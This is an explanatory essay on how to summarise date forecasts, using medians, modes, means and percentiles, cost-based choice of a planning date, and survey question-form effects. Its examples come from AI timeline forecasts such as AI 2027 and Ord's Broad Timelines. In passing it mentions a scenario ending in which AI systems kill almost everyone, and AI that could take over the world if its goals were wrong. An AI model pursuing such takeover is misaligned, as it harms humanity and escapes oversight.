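# Summarising an uncertain date: medians, quartiles and the probability of a milestone before a given year

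## What a timeline forecast is and which numbers describe it

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date of a defined event, called the milestone. The milestone might be the first crewed landing on Mars, or the arrival of an AI system that does any intellectual job as well as the best human experts. The forecaster spreads belief over many years, with more on some than on others. People who pass on such a forecast nearly always reduce it to one or two numbers, such as "2039", "one chance in four by 2033" or "74% before 2050". This is fine if the listener knows what kind of number it is, but often the listener doesn't, and two years from the same forecast can then look like a disagreement.

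The usual way to write down the whole forecast is a cumulative curve, F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. Engineers use the same curve for the lifetimes of machine parts. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, defines F(t) as the probability that a randomly chosen unit will fail by time t, and works an example in which about 30% of a company's fuel pumps fail in their first five years. A pump maker can check F(t) by counting failed pumps, but a milestone such as the first Mars landing can happen only once, so its F(t) is a degree of belief. The engineers' models also assume that every unit eventually fails, so their curve rises to 1, whereas the curve for a milestone that might never happen levels off below 1.

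A reader can use the curve to find the probability of arrival before a given year, or the date by which arrival reaches a given probability. Going up from 2050 to the curve gives a probability of 74%, and going across from 50% to the curve and then down gives the start of 2039. Forecasters publish both kinds of number. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. One of the forecasters, Brendan, put 60% on its arrival by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Brendan's 50% date must therefore be earlier than January 2030, though the two published points do not show how much earlier. Both of Brendan's probabilities are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

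Subtracting the curve's height at one date from its height at a later date gives the probability of arrival between them. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, does this with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. His curve gives a 28% probability of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later.

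### The measures, and one forecast to try them on

Below, T is either the date the milestone is reached or the wait until then. The slope of the cumulative curve, f(t), shows how concentrated the probability is around each date.

| Measure | In words | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | The date by which the curve reaches a given probability p | t_p, where F(t_p) = p |
| Median | The 50th percentile: arrival by then is as likely as not | F(t_0.50) = 0.5 |
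| Quartiles | The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | t_0.25, t_0.50, t_0.75 |
| Interquartile range | The span that holds the middle half of the probability | t_0.75 − t_0.25 |
| Mode | The single most likely date, where the slope peaks | the t that maximises f(t) |
| Mean | The average date, each weighted by its probability | E[T] = ∫ t f(t) dt |
| Probability of never | The share of belief that no date receives | 1 − F(∞) |

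For a worked example, take a forecaster who writes on 1 January 2027 and believes that the wait is lognormal, with a median of 12 years and a log standard deviation of 1. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the wait follows the ordinary bell curve. The probability of arrival within t years is then

F(t) = Φ(ln(t / 12)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve, a function that any spreadsheet has. (With a log standard deviation σ other than 1, divide the logarithm by σ first.) "Before 2050" means before 1 January 2050, which is 23 years away. The logarithm of 23/12 is 0.65, and Φ(0.65) is 0.74, hence the 74%.

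Inverting the formula converts a probability to a date: t_p = 12 × exp(z_p), where z_p is the point on the bell curve with probability p below it. For the 25th percentile, z is −0.674, which gives 6.1 years, or February 2033. The mode of a lognormal wait is the median times exp(−σ²), here 12 × 0.37 = 4.4 years. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), here 12 × 1.65 = 19.8 years.

| Measure | Wait in years | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
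|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 3.3 | spring 2030 | 10% |
| Mode | 4.4 | mid-2031 | 16% |
| 25th percentile | 6.1 | February 2033 | 25% |
| Median | 12.0 | January 2039 | 50% |
| Mean | 19.8 | October 2046 | 69% |
| 75th percentile | 23.6 | July 2050 | 75% |
| 90th percentile | 43.2 | March 2070 | 90% |

So this forecaster can honestly give 2031, 2033, 2039 or 2046 as the date. A colleague who heard "2031" and a journalist who heard "2046" would probably assume they had spoken to people on opposite sides of a debate. The best date to give depends on what the listener will do with it. The gaps between the dates depend on how uncertain the forecaster is. If the log standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 and the median stays the same, the mode moves to 2036 and the mean to 2040.

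A low percentile is an early date. The 10th percentile in the table is 2030, so the forecaster thinks arrival before then is unlikely. Percentiles are easy to read backwards because people also rank scenarios by speed, and on that scale a high percentile is early. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". As a date, that is the 20th percentile, with about 80% of the probability on slower outcomes. In the running example, the 20th percentile falls in early 2032 and the 80th in late 2054, so a reader who confused the two would be off by more than 22 years.

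Even in the mode, the single most likely year, the milestone is usually unlikely to happen. In the example, the mode is 2031, with a probability of about 5.5%, and the median year, 2039, has about 3%. Kokotajlo's curve is more concentrated, with its peak in 2028, yet the Forethought essay puts the chance of arrival by that point at only 27%.

The mean date is finite only if the milestone is certain to arrive eventually. The running example meets this condition because a lognormal wait always ends. If the forecaster moves one percentage point of probability to "never", the median shifts by about eight weeks, but the mean becomes infinite. Any average the forecaster quotes must then be conditional on the milestone arriving. A median can be conditional in the same way.

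"By 2050" can mean before the start of that year or before its end. The choice hardly matters in the example, where the probability is 74% before the start of 2050 and 76% before its end. It matters more for years close to the forecast date. The probability is 8% before the start of 2030 and 14% before its end.

### Why the curve leans to the right

In the running example, the mode comes first, then the median, then the mean. The lower quartile is 5.9 years before the median, while the upper quartile is 11.6 years after it. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed. Forecasts of dates tend to have this shape because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot have a date in the past, but it can have one very far in the future. Half of the forecaster's probability lies in the twelve years between 2027 and 2039, and the other half is spread over all later years, with a tenth of the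 total beyond 2070.

In *The Median Isn't the Message*, a reprinted essay, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould (2013) describes being diagnosed with abdominal mesothelioma in July 1982 and reading that median survival was eight months after discovery. He reasoned that half the patients live longer than that, though he thought most people would read the figure as "I will probably be dead in eight months". He also reasoned that the distribution would be skewed, because the shorter survival times had to fall between zero and eight months, while the longer ones could extend for years. The data did have that long tail, and Gould had reason to expect to be in it because he was young, his disease had been caught early and he had the best treatment available. He died in 2002, twenty years after the diagnosis.

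A floor at the present skews a forecast strongly towards later dates only when it is close compared with the forecast's spread. If the forecaster in the example were nearly sure of the date, with a log standard deviation of 0.1, the quartiles would be 11.2 and 12.8 years and the curve would look almost symmetrical. A hard deadline can skew a forecast the other way, because the probability piles up just before it. Forecasts of advanced AI have a wide spread and no such deadline, so they skew strongly towards later dates.

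Where progress compounds, there is another reason to expect a lopsided forecast. People who are unsure how fast something moves tend to be wrong by a factor, and the same factor in either direction changes the wait by different numbers of years. If the expected wait is 12 years, progress at twice the expected speed shortens it by 6 years, while progress at half the speed lengthens it by 12. A lognormal curve treats those two errors as equally likely, and in the running example the quartiles are almost exactly half and double the median wait. NIST gives an argument for using the curve with machine parts, which goes back to Kolmogorov in 1941. When damage grows in many small random steps, each in proportion to the damage already there, the time until it reaches a critical level should be roughly lognormal. Applying this to technology is an argument by analogy, so it only makes the lognormal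 a reasonable first guess at the shape.

Published forecasts suggest that the lognormal guess is decent for the early part of the curve but puts the late percentiles too early. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, about 12 years after the essay. The 10th percentile is 3 years away, and Ord puts about one chance in five on the next 5 years. The running example gives 3.3 years and 19%, so the two nearly coincide up to the median. But Ord's 90th percentile is 100 years away, against 43 in the example. Kokotajlo's forecast also has a long late tail. The median is 4 years away and the 10th percentile about 1, a ratio of four. A lognormal curve with the same ratio above the median would put the 90th percentile at 16 years, but Kokotajlo puts it at more than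 25.

### What "a two-year timeline" leaves unstated

In conversation, people rarely say which measure they are using. In the post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), Lewis describes being confused by remarks such as "I have a two-year AGI timeline", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board. Lewis first took the two years as a mean, but that cannot be right for anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving, because their mean is infinite or undefined. The remaining candidates are the mean conditional on AGI arriving, the median, or some other percentile. Lewis guesses that most speakers intend the median, because well-known sources, including the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, use it when they define their terms. Speakers may also have no particular measure in mind. One reader replied that they usually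 think of the mode, and noted that this makes timelines look shorter.

If the speaker's curve has the same shape as the running example and only its scale is unknown, we can calculate how much the median depends on which measure "two years" refers to. If it is the median, the speaker sees a 50% chance of arrival within two years. If it is the mode, that chance is 16% and the median is 5.4 years. If it is the mean, the chance is 69% and the median is under 15 months. The longest of these medians is more than four times the shortest. Lewis recommends occasionally naming the measure, and mentioning the probability that the milestone never arrives if it is not negligible.

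*AI 2027* reached the public without that, and the year in its title had by then changed from a median to a mode. When writing began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, but Astral Codex Ten explains that the team kept the original date because 2027 was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, but the co-author Eli Lifland recalled on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that basically all of them saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

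Newspapers then reported that the authors had pushed their date back, which they had, but by less than it seemed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Washington Post, for one, had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The group admits that this was an easy mistake to make, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. By its own record, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Counting from 2027 instead adds a year that doesn't reflect any change in belief. The same mistake would produce a much larger error with a curve as wide as the running example. A forecaster who gave the mode, 2031, one month and the median,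 2039, the next would seem to have added almost eight years without changing their mind.

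## Choosing between the median, the most likely year, the mean and an early percentile

Someone who has the whole curve but must act on a single date should start with the loss from being wrong in each direction. Suppose a regulator wants trained staff, legal powers and an emergency plan in place before the milestone, and must pick a date to be ready by. If the milestone comes before that date, each year the regulator is unprepared causes a loss of *a*. If it comes after it, each year the staff and the plan sit idle causes a loss of *b*.

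Call the planning date x, and suppose the regulator puts it off a little. With probability F(x) the milestone has already arrived, so the delay adds unprepared time at a cost of *a* per year. With probability 1 − F(x) the milestone is still to come, and the delay saves idle time worth *b* per year. Putting the date off pays as long as *b*(1 − F(x)) is more than *a*F(x), so the best date is where the two are equal:

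F(x) = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The best planning date is therefore a percentile, and the two costs determine which one. The table gives dates for the running example, the forecaster with a median wait of 12 years from January 2027.

| An unprepared year costs | Best percentile | Date in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| a third as much as an idle year | 75th | July 2050 |
| the same | 50th (the median) | January 2039 |
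| three times as much | 25th | February 2033 |
| nine times as much | 10th | spring 2030 |

Few regulators could say whether their ratio is three or five, but a rough estimate is enough. If the true ratio is three, planning for the 25th percentile has an expected loss equal to 16.1 idle years. The expected loss rises to 16.9 for the 10th percentile, which is almost three years too cautious, 19.2 for the median and 30.3 for the mean.

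The derivation assumes that every unprepared year is equally bad. If the harm builds up, so that five unprepared years are more than five times as bad as one, the regulator should be ready earlier than the formula implies. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that the same percentile stays best if some calendar years matter more than others, provided that they matter more by the same factor for both kinds of error. He also showed that if the harm from errors follows another pattern, the best date is generally not a fixed percentile.

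The rule still works if the milestone may never happen, but the regulator has to use the full curve rather than the one conditional on arrival. If the forecaster in the example moved 20% of the probability to "never" and kept the rest in the same proportions, the 25th percentile would shift from February 2033 to May 2034.

The mean is the right number for budgeting a payment that recurs until the milestone arrives. If the regulator pays a monitoring team a fixed sum every year until then, the expected total is 19.8 years' pay, and a budget based on the median would cover only 12. The mean is also the best planning date if the cost of an error grows with its square and is the same in both directions. The mode is best when only an exact guess of the year earns a reward. In the running example, planning for the mode does well when the cost ratio is three, at 16.4 idle years, but only because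 this curve peaks near the 16th percentile.

Another practical advantage of an early percentile is that forecasters often disagree less about it. If two curves have the same shape but one is stretched, they are closest together in years at the early end. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, gives forecasts by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead for the Automated Coder, the AI that would make human software engineers dispensable. Their 10th percentiles run from January to June 2027, their medians from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90th percentiles from April 2030 to October 2070. A regulator with a cost ratio of nine could have planned for the first half of 2027 without deciding which forecaster was right.

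### Projects with a fixed lead time

Some decisions require only the probability that the milestone will arrive within a given period, not a planning date. Suppose a project takes L years to produce a benefit and would be worthless if the milestone came first. Its expected value is then 1 − F(L) times what it would otherwise be, where F(L) is the probability that the milestone arrives within L years.

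In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies this to writing a book. Ord allows about five years to plan the book, find a publisher, write it, get it published and let it have an effect. Since Ord puts about one chance in five on transformative AI within five years, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. After finishing *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, Ord thought there was no time to write another, but now considers that argument weaker than it had seemed. The calculation doesn't use Ord's median of 2038, which could be 2034 or 2060 without changing the answer, as long as the chance for the first five years stayed the same.

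The answer depends on the forecaster. On the Kokotajlo curve that Ord discusses, the median is four years away, so the same book would lose more than half its value. Longer projects lose more, even on a slow curve. In the running example, a ten-year project keeps 57% of its value, so to be the better choice it has to be worth about 1.7 times as much as a project that produces its value within a year. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years would still find it the best about half the time after allowing for this loss, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

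Ord points out that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work that pays off soon, and that this effect sometimes outweighs the risk of being too late. The formula treats every late project as a total loss, although many still have some value. A doctoral student, for instance, can do useful research before finishing the degree.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

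Scenario writers have a fair reason to use the mode. They need one story in which each event leads to the next, and the most likely year is a natural place to set it. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. That November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note near the top of *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

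A story built from the most likely event at each step also tends to leave out surprises. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely version of each month doesn't include it, yet over three years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^36, or about two in three. A writer who asks every month what will most likely happen next will likewise rarely include delays such as a chip shortage or a failed training run, so the story reaches its end sooner than the writer actually expects. People who plan building work or software make the same mistake when they add up the time for each step and allow no extra time for things going wrong.

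In January 2026, after the group published a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) compared a supposed prediction of April 2027 with a new forecast of 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Most readers would take that as a delay of about seven years.

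But nobody dies in April 2027 in the scenario. As Lifland summarised it on AXRP, AI systems come close to fully automating coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence about a year later. In one of the two endings, they kill almost everyone in 2030. Lifland also thought that Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence might have been 2030 when they started writing. If so, 2034 was about four years later than his earlier median.

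The AI Futures Project published its correction the same month. It named four outlets, including the Guardian and the Independent, that had compared the old mode with the new model's output with every input set to its median. That output can differ a good deal from the median of the model's results, and the authors adjust those results further to make their own forecasts. The four outlets had also taken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's inputs by default, which gave later dates. So their stories compared one person's most likely year with a model run on another's assumptions. The group has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

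Comparing median with median, or mode with mode, gives smaller delays. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, and his mode by only one, from 2027 to 2028, based on the January curve that Ord discusses.

### How the authors' medians moved

The delay didn't last. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two columns are for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone. The April 2026 dates for AGI are approximate because the group reported only that those dates had moved about a year and a half closer.

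| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Coder, Kokotajlo | Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

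Kokotajlo's median moved a year later in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. Lifland's moved a year earlier by April, after two versions of their model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone close to the Automated Coder. Both medians then moved later over the rest of the year. These changes are small compared with their earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 as recently as 2021.

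The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again in April, chiefly because AI systems were handling longer coding tasks sooner than the group had expected. The August forecasts were earlier still, but they are not fully comparable with April's. In August the group specified that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, which it had previously left unclear. A forecaster who had been allowing for government limits on AI and then stopped would report an earlier median without learning anything new about the technology.

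The biggest change came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%. The group gives AGI, as defined in the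 table, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The authors are now much more confident in 2027 than they were in April 2025, although the full title of that update, which ends with the prediction that the intelligence explosion will happen "in 2027 after all", sounds like a return to their old forecast. In April 2025, 2027 was only their most likely year, and their medians were later. Now each of them puts more than half the probability of a superhuman AI researcher on 2027 alone.

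The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) saw the same evidence but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The difference in probability is small, but it puts Mowshowitz's median outside 2027 and the group's inside it. Reporting only the medians would make the disagreement look larger than it is.

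### Ord's case for broad timelines

The history of these medians partly supports Ord's view that people should mostly stop describing such forecasts with one number. *Broad Timelines* uses Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 as its main example because he was well known for expecting AI soon. The curve's most likely year is 2028, its median is 2030, and its 10th and 90th percentiles are 2027 and some time after 2050. Ord expects almost anyone who hears "four years", the time from 2026 to the median, to understand something like three to five. He thinks a policymaker who grasped the whole curve would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when AI will arrive, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast but still prefers it to "four years".

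Ord also argues that such a forecast should be wide. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both are well informed, so anyone making a narrow forecast near either date would need a strong reason to think the other forecaster was mistaken. This argument has force for an outsider who can't judge the technical dispute, but less for someone with new evidence that others have not yet taken in. The AI Futures Project would presumably say that its November update rests on such evidence.

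Planning for a single number can fail even when the number is correct. On Kokotajlo's curve, the next US presidential term was the most likely, at 35%, but a government that prepared only for that term would ignore the 28% chance of arrival during the current one. Under the cost rule, a planner with a cost ratio of three would want to be ready before the current term ends, because the curve has passed 25% by then.

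The rule is limited here because it assumes that the same preparations will work whenever the milestone arrives. Ord thinks that by 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulation. Preparing for a late arrival would then mean doing different things, such as training students or founding a research field, and a single planning date can't represent that. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from much shorter timelines, and considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

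Ord's readers were mostly persuaded about planning but less so about communication. One liked distributions but thought that most friends would need a long explanation to understand one. This reader had tried telling people "between 2030 and 2040", which they seemed to find vague and unhelpful. Another reader suggested giving the quartiles, as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit, but the first replied that three numbers would confuse most people even more. Ord agreed that the problem was unsolved and suggested a sentence with two dates, one that experts can't rule out and one by which they think arrival is probable. This gives an early percentile and a late one in ordinary words, and it seems a reasonable compromise.

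Other readers argued over whether a concrete early year is a better warning. A prominent forecaster who sees a serious risk much sooner than the public expects arguably should say so, even if the chance is below 50%. The objection is that people treat a named year as a deadline. Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many will write off the authors and anyone associated with them, and one reader would have preferred a scenario set between 2028 and 2030 for that reason. One of the scenario's authors thought the mode was a fair choice as long as it lay between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. The running example just meets the percentile condition, with its mode at the 16th percentile, but a slightly wider lognormal curve would not. The openness condition was harder to meet, since the explanatory note was published more than seven months after the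 scenario.

People can check concrete dates early, whereas an 80% interval that stretches past 2050 gives them very little to test in its first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

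The most important objection for planning is that work on early scenarios may make more difference. One reader put a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Although this forecast is fairly broad, the reader thought most people should work on the early scenarios, because fewer people are prepared for them, they are more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that looks like today's. The reader also expected work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI came early.

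The cost rule can take this argument into account. Suppose that an hour of work does three times as much good if AI arrives before the 25th percentile as it does if AI arrives later. The earliest quarter of the probability then has as much weight as the other three quarters combined, so someone who divides their effort by weight would put half of it there. This is a reason to plan around an early percentile, but the planner still needs the curve to find that percentile. If the cost of being unprepared already includes this leverage, multiplying by three would count it twice.

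Ord agrees that governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but disagrees with another reader about people who already work on AI risk. Ord suspects that many of them have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early dates. The other reader thought they hedge too little against an early arrival, because much of their research can help only if someone has years to act on it. This disagreement is hard to settle without knowing how they divide their time, and Ord concedes that the full picture is hard to know.

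## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Forecasters can be asked for the probability of arrival by a given year (a fixed-year question) or for the year by which arrival reaches a given probability (a fixed-probability question). Both answers are points on the same curve, so someone with consistent beliefs should give the same forecast either way. The forecaster in the running example would give 2039 as the 50% year and 50% as the chance of arrival by the start of 2039.

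Most people don't seem to give consistent forecasts when asked for a year and when asked for a probability. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions each time.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 the survey team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in at least one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers responded, or 15% of those with a working address.

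A random half of the respondents got fixed-probability questions, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed-year questions, which usually asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent got the same form of question throughout. Because the split was random, the two groups should have held much the same views, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question form.

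The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. It had usable answers from 875 people in the fixed-probability group and 837 in the fixed-year group, whose last question asked for a probability at 40 years instead of 50. An earlier survey had used 40 by mistake, and the team kept it so that results would stay comparable. Another 774 people answered about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

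Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw median answers, before any curve fitting.

| Median answer | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
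| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The answers about tasks contradict each other. At least half of the people who gave a 50% year put it 20 years away or sooner, so each of them thought arrival within 20 years at least as likely as not. If the other group had held the same views, its median probability for 20 years would have been 50% or more, and it was 30%. (This argument works for medians but not for means. The mean answer for the 90% year was about 457,000 years, because a few respondents wrote "never" and the team recorded that as 100 million years.)

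The fixed-year group reached a 10% chance after 10 years and a 50% chance after 40, twice the other group's 5 and 20 years. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio when they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% chance after 34 years for the fixed-year group and 17 for the other.

For occupations, the fixed-probability group put the 50% year 70 years away, while the fixed-year group gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. Although this contrast looks even more dramatic than the one for tasks, the two answers are compatible, since someone could expect a lot of the probability to fall between year 50 and year 70. The groups do conflict on the 10% point, which the fixed-probability group put at 40 years and the fixed-year group at 50, but that gap is proportionally much smaller than the one for tasks.

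The effect also appears for ordinary jobs. For retail salespeople, about 85% of the fixed-probability group put the 50% year at 2043 or earlier. In the fixed-year group, the median chance by 2043 was exactly 50%, so at least half of that group put the chance at 50% or lower.

In 2016 and 2022, the fixed-year form also gave later dates. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, showed the same pattern in 2016. The group calls its evidence "modest" and had not seen the effect elsewhere.

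The effect is large enough to distort comparisons between surveys. The published forecast for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, while the two forms of the question gave answers 17 years apart in 2023. If one survey had used only fixed years and the next only fixed probabilities, the forecast could have shifted by more than 13 years even if no researcher had changed their mind. The published shift is more reliable because both surveys mixed the forms in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years away, was closer than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

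These numbers are out of date as forecasts. The respondents gave them more than three years ago, and the more recent *AI 2027* predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. AI Impacts ran a fourth round of the survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers are still useful as an experiment on how people respond to questions about dates.

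### Tasks and occupations

The same survey contains a larger discrepancy. The published medians, which combine both forms of the question, were 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines doing every occupation. In all three surveys, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks. It should if anything be earlier, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks.

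Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they do not know the cause. If the two milestones are the same event, the gap is an effect of wording. But the questions also differed in other ways, since only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about all occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

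In the preprint of the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest some explanations. Respondents may have expected a major disruption to science, or thinking through particular jobs may have changed their expectations. They may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may have estimated when employers would actually use the machines, despite the instructions.

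Disruption can't explain much of the gap. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. For disruption alone to turn 30% into 2%, respondents would have to think a major disruption to science in that time was more than 90% likely. The lead-up questions seem a better explanation. Someone who has just named one of the hardest jobs to automate, and guessed a date for it, will probably give a date at least as late for all jobs. The team could test this by leaving out those questions for a random half of the respondents.

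People who quote the survey mostly quote the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that reported either figure. Six gave only the earlier date, from the tasks question, one gave both, and none gave only the occupations result. Adamczewski would rather pool the two into a single headline number, arguing that readers will remember only one anyway. Pooling stops people from picking the figure they like, but it also hides how differently respondents answered two nearly identical questions. In a footnote, Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

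### Why the form might matter

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer to a general-knowledge question. About 43% of the answers fell outside their ranges, when 2% should have.

Peter Juslin, Pia Wennerholm and Henrik Olsson showed in 1999 that this overconfidence is much larger when people produce an interval around an unknown quantity than when they judge how likely a given statement is to be true. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people questions such as what year the first hot-air balloon flew. People's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, but the same people were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers. They also did better when they gave the low and high ends of an interval separately. The same year, Anders Winman,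 Patrik Hansson and Juslin gave people a ready-made interval and asked for the probability that it contained the answer, and the overconfidence almost disappeared.

The parallel with dates is close. Giving a 10% year and a 90% year produces an 80% interval, while giving the chance of arrival by 2043 means judging a ready-made interval that runs from today to 2043. So this research suggests that the years people give for fixed probabilities will be too close together, and that the probabilities they give for fixed years will be more realistic.

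Overly narrow intervals alone don't explain the early half of the curve in the AI survey. They would have left the 50% year where it was and moved the 10% year later, towards it. In the fixed-probability group, both years were earlier. They were also no closer together in proportion, since the 50% date was four times as far away as the 10% date on both forms. Narrow intervals may still have affected the late end. The fixed-probability group's 90% year was only 50 years away, while the other group had just reached even odds at 40. We can't tell from the survey whether this happened for tasks, because it had no fixed-year question beyond 40 years.

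The experiments also used questions with known answers, where people could draw on half-remembered facts about similar things, and nobody has such facts about machines that can do every job. People probably also underestimate the spread of dates decades away, but the experiments give little reason to expect their medians to move by a factor of two.

Doubt about whether the milestone will ever arrive could affect the medians. Respondents asked about a fixed year can express that doubt by giving a low probability for every year. Those asked about a fixed probability have to write "never", and the mean of 457,000 years implies that only about four of the 875 did so for the 90% year. If the rest gave dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives, their median of 20 years is conditional on its arrival. Someone who gave that date but also put 40% on "never" would give the milestone a 30% chance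 of arriving within 20 years, which is the fixed-year group's median.

Experts do report some doubt that a milestone will happen when a survey asks about it separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026, which defined AGI as affordable AI that beats very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Panellists first gave the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. The experts' median was 80%. Doubt on that scale would lower a 50% probability to 40%, a drop about half as large as the gap between the question forms in the 2023 survey.

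This explanation does not fit the answers about retail salespeople well. The fixed-year group's median chance of automating that job by 2073 was 90%, which leaves at most 10% for "never", yet the two forms of the question still produced widely different answers.

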